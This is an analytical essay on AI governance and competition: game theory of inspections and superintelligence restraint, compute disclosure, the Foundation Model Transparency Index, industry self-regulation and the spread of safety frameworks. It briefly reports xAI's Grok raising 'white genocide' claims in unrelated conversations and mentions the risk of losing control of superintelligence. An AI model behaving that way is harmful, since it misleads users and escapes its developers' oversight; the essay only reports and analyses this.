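Suppose country B has promised not to build a weapon and country A inspects it. B gets 6 points if it complies, 10 if it cheats undetected and 2 if A catches it cheating. If inspections catch cheating with probability *q*, B can expect 10 − 8*q* from cheating, so it complies when *q* is at least 50%. A gets 6 points if it keeps the agreement and 4 + 3*q* if it breaks the agreement and uses what its inspectors learned, so it keeps the agreement when *q* is no more than 67%. Inspections that catch between 50% and 67% of cheating therefore keep both sides in the agreement. If inspections revealed more, so that A could get 4 + 5*q* by breaking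 the agreement, A would break it whenever *q* was above 40%, and no level of inspection would keep both sides in.

If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, the two countries could always find an agreement that left both better off, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman found that, in practice, inspections have often revealed too much. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for banned weapons, even though it had suspended its programs by 1996, because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Countries did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

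Domestic politics can change how much monitoring a country will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may add light monitoring as a hedge, while rivals that expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

AI looks hard to inspect because military and civilian systems use the same chips and often the same models, and because an inspector who could read a developer's training code would learn the developer's most valuable secrets. AI companies already face a similar trade-off between openness and secrecy with outside evaluators. For example, METR's published report on Anthropic has redactions.

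In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that countries are unlikely to agree on arms control for AI in general, but think they could agree not to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The usual argument for racing is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, countries might go to war to prevent a rival from gaining it, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. A country that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

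This makes the race an assurance game in which cooperation is fairly easy. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and *p* + 1 from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%. In the earlier examples the threshold was between 50% and 75%. Inspectors could therefore miss a lot and still reassure each side enough to hold back.

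Katzke and Futerman also think inspections would reveal less than Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see. No part of the economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed, and countries could keep the computers that train it apart from those that run military AI.

The argument depends on governments taking the dangers seriously. In another example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States cares only about survival, it goes ahead. Holding back would be the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of Chinese development below 10%. A government that was 99% confident of controlling its system would want that chance to be below 1%, which would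 require much better inspections.

The argument also depends on the cost of training. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms let them build superintelligence with much less computing power.

### What 10²⁶ operations means to a rival

AI companies used to publish how much computing power they used for training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put the total at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. In March 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 left out this figure, the size of the model and the hardware. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Companies that sell access to closed models have mostly kept such figures secret since. OpenAI had begun with openness as part of its identity, so its move to secrecy was the kind of switch that Bostrom had described.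 Outsiders can't tell how much of this secrecy is for safety, because it also protects profits.

Outsiders have had to estimate how much computation developers use for training. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (learned number) that the model uses, for each token (word or piece of a word) in the training text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed from the memory capacity of Google's chips that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters and use perhaps 800 billion at a time. By the rule of thumb, training a model like that would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 21 trillion tokens. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, also says that Anthropic had probably scaled up its training. Anthropic attributed the gains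 it could identify to human research. It withheld the details as too sensitive, but told outside reviewers more.

The 10²⁶ figure already had legal importance. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above it, and although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, California used the same threshold in a law passed later that year. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece on new models, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

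In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. By the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 had reported this and described the figure as contrary to the industry's intuition.

A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost about $140 million, which many companies and governments could afford. But the $140 million covers only a single training run for each model, and leaves out the experiments that Anthropic needed to find its methods.

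A rival might conclude from this that Anthropic's methods are far better than its own and that it is further behind than it thought. In the race models, a laggard that knows it is far behind competes less. The rival might instead conclude that it has enough computing power to reach the frontier and lacks only the methods, especially if it has more computing power than Anthropic. That would give it a reason to spend more on research, hire Anthropic's staff or try to steal its secrets. Any rival might also worry that Anthropic could make its models much stronger just by spending more on training.

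On any of these readings, a rival has little reason to believe that Anthropic is holding back. A low figure might have been evidence of restraint if the models had been weak, but Anthropic said that some of them advanced the frontier. So the disclosure is more likely to encourage rivals than to reassure them, although nobody has yet shown that it changed any rival's behavior.

Its effect on a possible agreement is different. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figure bad news for plans to verify international agreements by monitoring computing power. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors have to visit more places, including ones with other secrets, which worsens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.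 Katzke and Futerman conceded the same difficulty in their footnote. But Anthropic's statement only revealed this problem, which its methods had created. Negotiators who had set a limit of 10²⁶ without knowing this would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

It is less clear how many of the strongest models inspectors would have missed. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a statement about "most" models doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more compute. If they did, the best models may still need the kind of data center that inspectors can find. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the largest amount of compute it used for any model that year, which would be more useful to both negotiators and competitors than a statement about most models.

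## Disclosure aimed at customers, staff, investors and regulators

Besides competitors, an AI developer's publications reach customers choosing a model, engineers choosing an employer, investors deciding where to put their money, and regulators deciding whom to watch. On the reputation view, a developer publishes mainly to influence these groups. Economists have studied this kind of disclosure since the early 1980s. They began with the optimistic result that, under the right conditions, almost every company tells the truth about itself even though no law requires it.

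### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. It applies when a company can stay silent but cannot lie, disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the company has the information.

Suppose a test measures the quality of a developer's safety work on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Customers give each developer credit equal to the score they expect it to have. If nobody publishes a score, customers expect 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then expect the developers that haven't published to average 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. The expected score of those that still haven't published falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only developers with a score of 0 have no reason to publish. Economists call this *unraveling*.

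In Spence's hiring model, a signal that costs everyone the same reveals nothing. Here, publishing a score costs every developer the same but still reveals the true score, because customers can check it and a developer that scored 20 cannot publish 80.

Unraveling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs each developer *c* points. A developer with a score of *x* gets *x* − *c* by publishing. If it stays silent along with everyone below it, it gets *x*/2, the average score customers expect from that group. The two are equal when *x* is 2*c*, so every developer below 2*c* stays silent. The lowest fifth stay silent at a cost of 10, the lowest 60% at a cost of 30, and everyone at a cost of 50 or more.

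### Where unraveling stops

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that disclosure may harm a company mainly by informing its competitors. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or good news that is too valuable to share, so they judge its silence less harshly. The harm depends greatly on the kind of information. A rival would learn almost nothing from a list of forbidden uses but might save months of work by reading a description of the training data.

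Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can withhold bad news when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free and test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Of every twelve developers, nine know their scores, and three have never run the test but cannot prove it. Developers with scores below about 33 then stay silent. These three average 17, while the three without results would average 50, so customers expect about 33 from a silent developer. One that scored 25 therefore does better by staying silent. This also gives a developer that fears a bad score a reason not to run the test.

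Even when neither problem applies, unraveling depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, guessers should assume that a silent player has a 1, so everyone with a higher number should reveal it.

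In practice, players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. If guessers guess 2.5 when a player says nothing, for example, players with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, although their numbers average 1.5. The players who withheld numbers anticipated this mistake, since their predictions of how guessers would react were accurate on average.

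Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when guessers did not get repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent developer knew. Even a few trusting customers are enough for low-scoring developers to benefit from silence. In the example with scores from 0 to 100 and free disclosure, suppose a third of customers assume a silent developer is average and the rest reason correctly. Every developer scoring below 25 then stays silent. VoxEU's article on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

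### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Rankings can make a developer's silence more noticeable. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) scored ten developers of *foundation models*, large models that can serve many purposes. Each company got one point for each of 100 items on which it had published enough information. The items cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; the model's features, including its abilities and risks; and how people use it after release.

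For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers collected the information about companies themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to send reports, and 14 did. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed, and the researchers compiled reports on six more. Two researchers score each item separately and settle any disagreements, and companies can then contest the result or add information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these company responses raised the average score by almost ten points that year.

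| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| **Highest score** | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| **Share of companies approached that sent reports** | Not requested | 74% | 30% |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for information. In their reports, companies disclosed an average of 16.6 items each that they had never published before. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) concluded that greater transparency is feasible and that the index helps bring it about. Disclosing many of these items must therefore have been little burden, and companies had not done so earlier because nobody was tracking what they disclosed.

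The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the items and the companies scored changed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, left only nine unchanged and made many of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and without these four the average would have been 49. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Participation also dropped, and that drop does not depend on the choice of items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, notes that Anthropic and Mistral sent reports in 2024 but left the researchers to prepare them in 2025.

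Among the companies that declined, one said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company selling to businesses. Such excuses help prevent unraveling, because an outsider who finds them plausible has less reason to take silence as bad news. The index now deals with one excuse, that a supplier or customer holds the information. A company can earn the point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming who has it. This lets outsiders distinguish companies that lack information from those that are withholding it, which customers in Dye's model cannot do.

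The 2025 results show large differences between items.

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| **Which uses it permits and forbids** | 13 |
| **Results of tests of the model's abilities** | 12 |
| **Who supplied the computing power** | 9 |
| **How it protects the model's weights from theft** | 8 |
| **Results of risk tests, published at release** | 4 |
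| **Computing power used in the final training run** | 2 |
| **Cost of building the model** | 2 |
| **Main sources of licensed training data** | 1 |
| **Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests** | 1 |
| **How far the training data overlaps with the tests** | 0 |

This is roughly what one would expect if companies weigh the goodwill they gain from disclosure against the harm it could do them. Wan and colleagues note that good results on tests of ability help to sell a model, while results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and companies that see their computing power as a competitive advantage have a reason to keep the figures private. Pressure can still get companies to disclose some items. Eight companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, although the study of compliance with the 2023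 White House commitments had found little public evidence on the promise to protect them. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures.

The audience seems to matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about training data and safeguards. But the most open companies may simply have fewer valuable secrets to protect, because their models were cheap to build. IBM, which scored 95, estimated that its model cost $10 million, and Writer, which scored 72, put its own at $7–8 million. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

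Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* takes the wide range of scores as a sign that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. The range is too wide for a single industry-wide incentive to explain. But companies with different customers and secrets also have different incentives, so the range does not show that incentives are unimportant.

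Five of the largest American developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. This is close to what the reputation view predicts. The scores also mean that the companies most likely to be racing each other publish little of what a rival would need to judge how fast they are progressing.

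### Responsible Care

An industry can also try to earn a reputation collectively. The American chemical industry tried this in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. They also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little about its reputation on its own.

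The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. The program consists of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work continually to reduce waste, for example, but set no limit on how much waste was acceptable. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. In the program's first decade, the association did not require outside verification and never expelled a company for falling short. One board member described the approach as gentle and lacking enforcement.

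King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

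Larger companies, companies with well-known names, and companies that made little besides chemicals were more likely to belong to the program. All of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, and they did not clean up faster after joining. In two of the four statistical models, they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

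King and Lenox suggest that the program worked as a smoke screen. Companies would otherwise have responded to public anger in different ways, and outsiders could have identified the serious ones. Instead, all members could point to the same codes, and a company that had an accident could say it had followed accepted practice. In signaling terms, a common standard that nobody enforces creates pooling where there might have been separation.

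However, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at about their earlier pace while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary standard can change competitors' behavior in ways its founders did not intend.

The study was possible only because the law already required every factory to report its emissions. No similar reporting requirement covers how carefully companies train AI models, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail without anyone being able to show it. AI safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's codes in that a company usually sets its own targets and judges whether it has met them. But each AI developer writes its own framework, so readers have more to compare.

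King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Their example is the nuclear industry's program described earlier. Its organizers twice gave the regulator their own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more effective programs often rely on third parties to check compliance, and discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care later introduced outside certification.

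### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive accepts that companies care about their reputations and thinks this can make the whole industry safer. Amodei calls the idea a "Race to the Top". It does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. It means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, in three ways:

- other companies adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them;
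- responsible practices attract the best staff, which encourages other companies to match them;
- detailed public analysis of risks helps society to oversee the industry.

Recruitment is the main example. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

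Suppose companies A and B compete for 20 engineers who care about a safety practice. Each engineer is worth $1 million a year to an employer, and the practice costs a company $8 million a year. If neither company adopts it, or both do, each hires ten engineers. If only A adopts it, A hires all 20 and is $2 million a year better off after paying for the practice. B can then win back its ten engineers by adopting it too, which leaves B $2 million a year better off than if it had not responded. Both companies then have ten engineers and the practice in place.

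Reputation changes what B gains, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma where customers and regulators penalized racing. B therefore does not need to trust A or even care about safety.

If the practice in this example cost $12 million, neither company would adopt it, because the ten extra engineers would not be worth that much. A long delay to a leading model could easily cost more than the extra recruits are worth. And if the engineers could not tell real adoption from a $1 million imitation, B would choose the imitation. The race to the top should therefore spread fairly cheap, visible practices more than expensive or hidden ones.

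Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to get others to improve, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws on this admission to argue that if Anthropic races to build superintelligence to set an example, it encourages others to join both races. Setting an example is not worth this if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, especially since a company in second place could set one too. How much this matters depends on how much Anthropic's position at the front speeds up the field, which Amodei does not estimate.

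Mowshowitz likes the idea of recruits telling other companies why they turned them down, but worries that the reasons they give may be unreliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may praise a safety practice for that reason, which would lead the other company to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. In terms of the earlier theory, turning down a job offer is a costly signal, but the explanation for it is cheap talk. Mowshowitz still expects the effects to be good in most cases, though they may not last if companies notice that adopting the practice does not help them hire.

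Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in the recruitment story, so outsiders cannot check how often interest turned into adoption. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is that no company should be setting the example. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, which proposed that developers let in embedded evaluators and that industry and democratic governments together control the pace of AI. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks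 they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that supervisors are there only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

Karpf also expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to lose their independence. If they earn a fifth of what company staff beside them earn for similar work, Karpf argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

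The evidence from Responsible Care supports Karpf on enforcement, and Amodei now partly agrees. The November essay proposes that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. That would answer the complaint that Anthropic can withdraw whenever it likes, but not that a company is helping to write its own rules. A rule based on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its competitors. It might still be a good rule, but Anthropic would have a reason to support it either way, so regulators would have to judge it on its merits.

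### Observations that would tell the two views apart

When a developer publishes something, both rivals and customers can see it, so it is hard to tell which of them the developer had in mind. The most informative cases are disclosures that would matter to one audience but not the other.

| What happens | Reciprocity view predicts | Reputation view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **A company shares information with rivals in private** | Rivals share information or show restraint in return | Rivals do little, since nobody else would notice |
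| **Rivals become more secretive, but customers and regulators still reward openness** | The company becomes more secretive too | The company stays open |
| **Customers and regulators lose interest, but rivals stay open** | The company stays open | The company becomes more secretive |
| **A company learns that a rival is holding back, and could race unnoticed** | It often holds back too | It races |

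If Amodei is right about a race to the top, we should expect companies to adopt a practice soon after losing staff or contracts for lacking it, starting with those competing for the same people. We should also expect them to keep following it when it becomes expensive, provided that recruits and customers still care and can see whether they do. If companies copy only the published policy, competition for recruits has changed their public statements but hasn't made them safer.

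The Transparency Index cannot settle whether companies disclose out of reciprocity or for the sake of their reputation. Participation fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, but companies may have lost interest because rivals were dropping out or because the public had stopped paying attention, and the annual scores don't show which came first. Records of the date of each disclosure would help more. Reciprocity becomes more likely if a company publishes its training figures a week after a rival does, with no law, share sale or hiring campaign in prospect. If it ignores several rivals' disclosures and then publishes just before a vote on regulation, reputation is the better explanation.

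## How safety frameworks and model specifications spread between companies

About a year and a half after Anthropic published its first safety framework, eleven more companies had one. Anthropic's unilateral move looks like a success if its rivals were reciprocating, but governments were also asking companies for these documents and setting deadlines for them, and several companies were taking advice from the same people.

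### Who published what, and when

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice in its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like every frontier model developer to have one.

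Before its AI safety summit on 1–2 November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling" (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Seven companies had answered by 27 October. One of them, OpenAI (2023), said it was developing a Preparedness Framework, and it published a first version on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company would discuss it the following week at the next summit, in Seoul.

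Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more signed later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **19 September 2023** | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
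| **1–2 November 2023** | British summit |
| **18 December 2023** | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| **17 May 2024** | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| **21 May 2024** | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| **Mid-2024** | Magic and Naver publish frameworks |
| **Around February 2025** | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia publish frameworks |

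In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed these twelve companies as having a framework. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published something narrower, IBM a summary of its existing practices and Samsung a framework covering only AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the twenty signatories.

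### What the companies copied

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures against misuse of released models** | 12 | None |
| **Oversight of the company's compliance** | 12 | None |
| **A process for updating the framework** | 12 | None |
| **Protection of model weights** | 11 | Naver |
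| **Capability thresholds** | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| **Timing of tests** | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| **Testing for a model's full capabilities** | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six companies have safety frameworks with all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every company adopted the elements that leave it the most discretion, such as a process for updating the framework, but fewer adopted the ones that could stop a project. Amazon, for example, has every element except conditions for halting development.

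METR counts an element as present even when companies mean quite different things by it. The first versions of the three earliest frameworks already differed.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | AI Safety Levels, modeled on biosafety levels in laboratories | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" in four areas |
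| **When to test again** | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After effective compute more than doubles, or a major breakthrough in algorithms | Aims for every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| **Protecting model weights** | Before training a model at the third level, make theft by anyone but a state unlikely | Tighten security by the time a model reaches "high" risk | Five levels of security, to match to the risk |
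| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause training or delay deployment | Deploy nothing above "medium" and develop nothing above "high" | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps |

All three companies based their testing intervals on *effective compute*, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that only just avoided triggering that alarm would be at two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next test with Anthropic's interval, and at about one-third with OpenAI's. With Google DeepMind's interval, it could already have reached the dangerous level, so DeepMind would need an earlier alarm to be equally safe.

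OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, while Google DeepMind planned to test less often and described its intervals only as an aim. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, DeepMind could run more precise tests instead of halting work. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to compare the six-page document with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

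Some later frameworks made a company's standards depend on what its competitors do. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out lowering its safeguards merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since this could lead to a "race to the bottom". Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Read literally, this lets Meta continue development if another company's model already makes the same attack possible. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

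Conditions like these make sense in an assurance game, where a company wants to hold back only if others do. But if every company has them, each can point to the others' weak security and nobody has to improve first. Anthropic's original policy had a similar but much narrower exception, under which the company might loosen its restrictions substantially if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe.

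xAI took a different approach from most companies and set numerical limits. Before deployment, its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Numbers make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

Anthropic may have borrowed ideas in return. Its first policy described dangerous misuse in general terms, as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Three months later, OpenAI's framework used a more specific threshold, based on whether a model could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory college biology course, create a weapon. Anthropic's May 2025 policy has a similar threshold, but its example of basic training is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

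Companies still haven't adopted many of their competitors' best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. If competition were steadily spreading the best practices, the gap should be smaller.

### Model specifications

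Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023. Anthropic said the list drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules that its rival DeepMind had written for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution.

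Both documents set out how much weight the model should give to instructions from its developer, from businesses that build products on it, and from users. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and worked examples. Anthropic sets a few absolute limits and otherwise tries to explain its reasons so that the model can use its own judgment.

OpenAI released the February 2025 version of the Model Spec under CC0, a license that gives up copyright as far as the law allows, and Anthropic did the same with its 2026 constitution. Anyone can copy, change, or train a model on either text without asking permission or giving credit. The license makes copying easier, but competitors could always have written similar rules of their own, because copyright protects wording, not ideas.

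Other large developers have published less. Google has published short guidelines on what its Gemini app should and should not produce. In May 2025, xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot Grok. It was responding to a scandal over Grok bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, rather than to a competitor's document. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots became public that August through a leak.

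### Imitation or common pressure

Other companies published frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, but that order does not show that Anthropic caused them to publish. Even a company that copied a rival's wording may have decided to write a framework for some other reason. Different reasons for publishing should leave different evidence.

If OpenAI wrote its safety framework in imitation of Anthropic's policy, its internal records should show that it started work or changed its plans after Anthropic published that policy in September 2023. Those records are not public, and what OpenAI has published is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognizes other organizations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, but the link in that sentence goes to ARC Evals, not Anthropic. OpenAI also had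 a related practice already. It and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The board's first case was GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI said it avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. But Anthropic had defined scaling to include better algorithms, so the two policies differed less than their names suggest, and OpenAI may have just wanted a name of its own.

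Similar wording is better evidence that companies read each other's frameworks. In 2024 Google DeepMind proposed "high-trust developer environments", with hardened, tamper-resistant workstations and enhanced logging, to protect its most sensitive models. Microsoft's 2025 framework describes the same measure in almost the same words. Microsoft also grades risks as low, medium, high or critical and assesses them before and after mitigation, as OpenAI did in 2023. Naver plans to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, a schedule much like DeepMind's. These similarities suggest where some of the later frameworks' contents came from, but not why the companies wrote them.

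*Shared staff and advisers.* If companies got the idea from the same people, their frameworks should resemble an outside proposal at least as closely as they resemble each other, and the companies should acknowledge the same sources. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. ARC Evals advised Anthropic on its policy and tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. METR publishes example drafts and offers to help companies write their own.

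When developing its security measures, Anthropic consulted researchers at the think tank RAND who were preparing a report on protecting model weights. Google DeepMind later matched its security levels to RAND's, and Magic based its own measures on the RAND report. Staff from competing companies had worked together before any of them had a framework. *Frontier AI regulation*, published by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues in July 2023, proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release and use the results to decide whether to release it. Its authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several outside institutes. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for their insights.

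If companies were responding to government summits, frameworks should appear just before them, and companies that had promised one should be more likely to publish. The timing fits this explanation very well. OpenAI announced its plan six days before the British summit began, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Nine companies published their first framework between Seoul and December 2025, an average of about one every two months, but at least six of them did so in February 2025, the month of the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Companies that already had frameworks also hurried to show progress. Google DeepMind (2025) issued its second version on 4 February, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed three days later.

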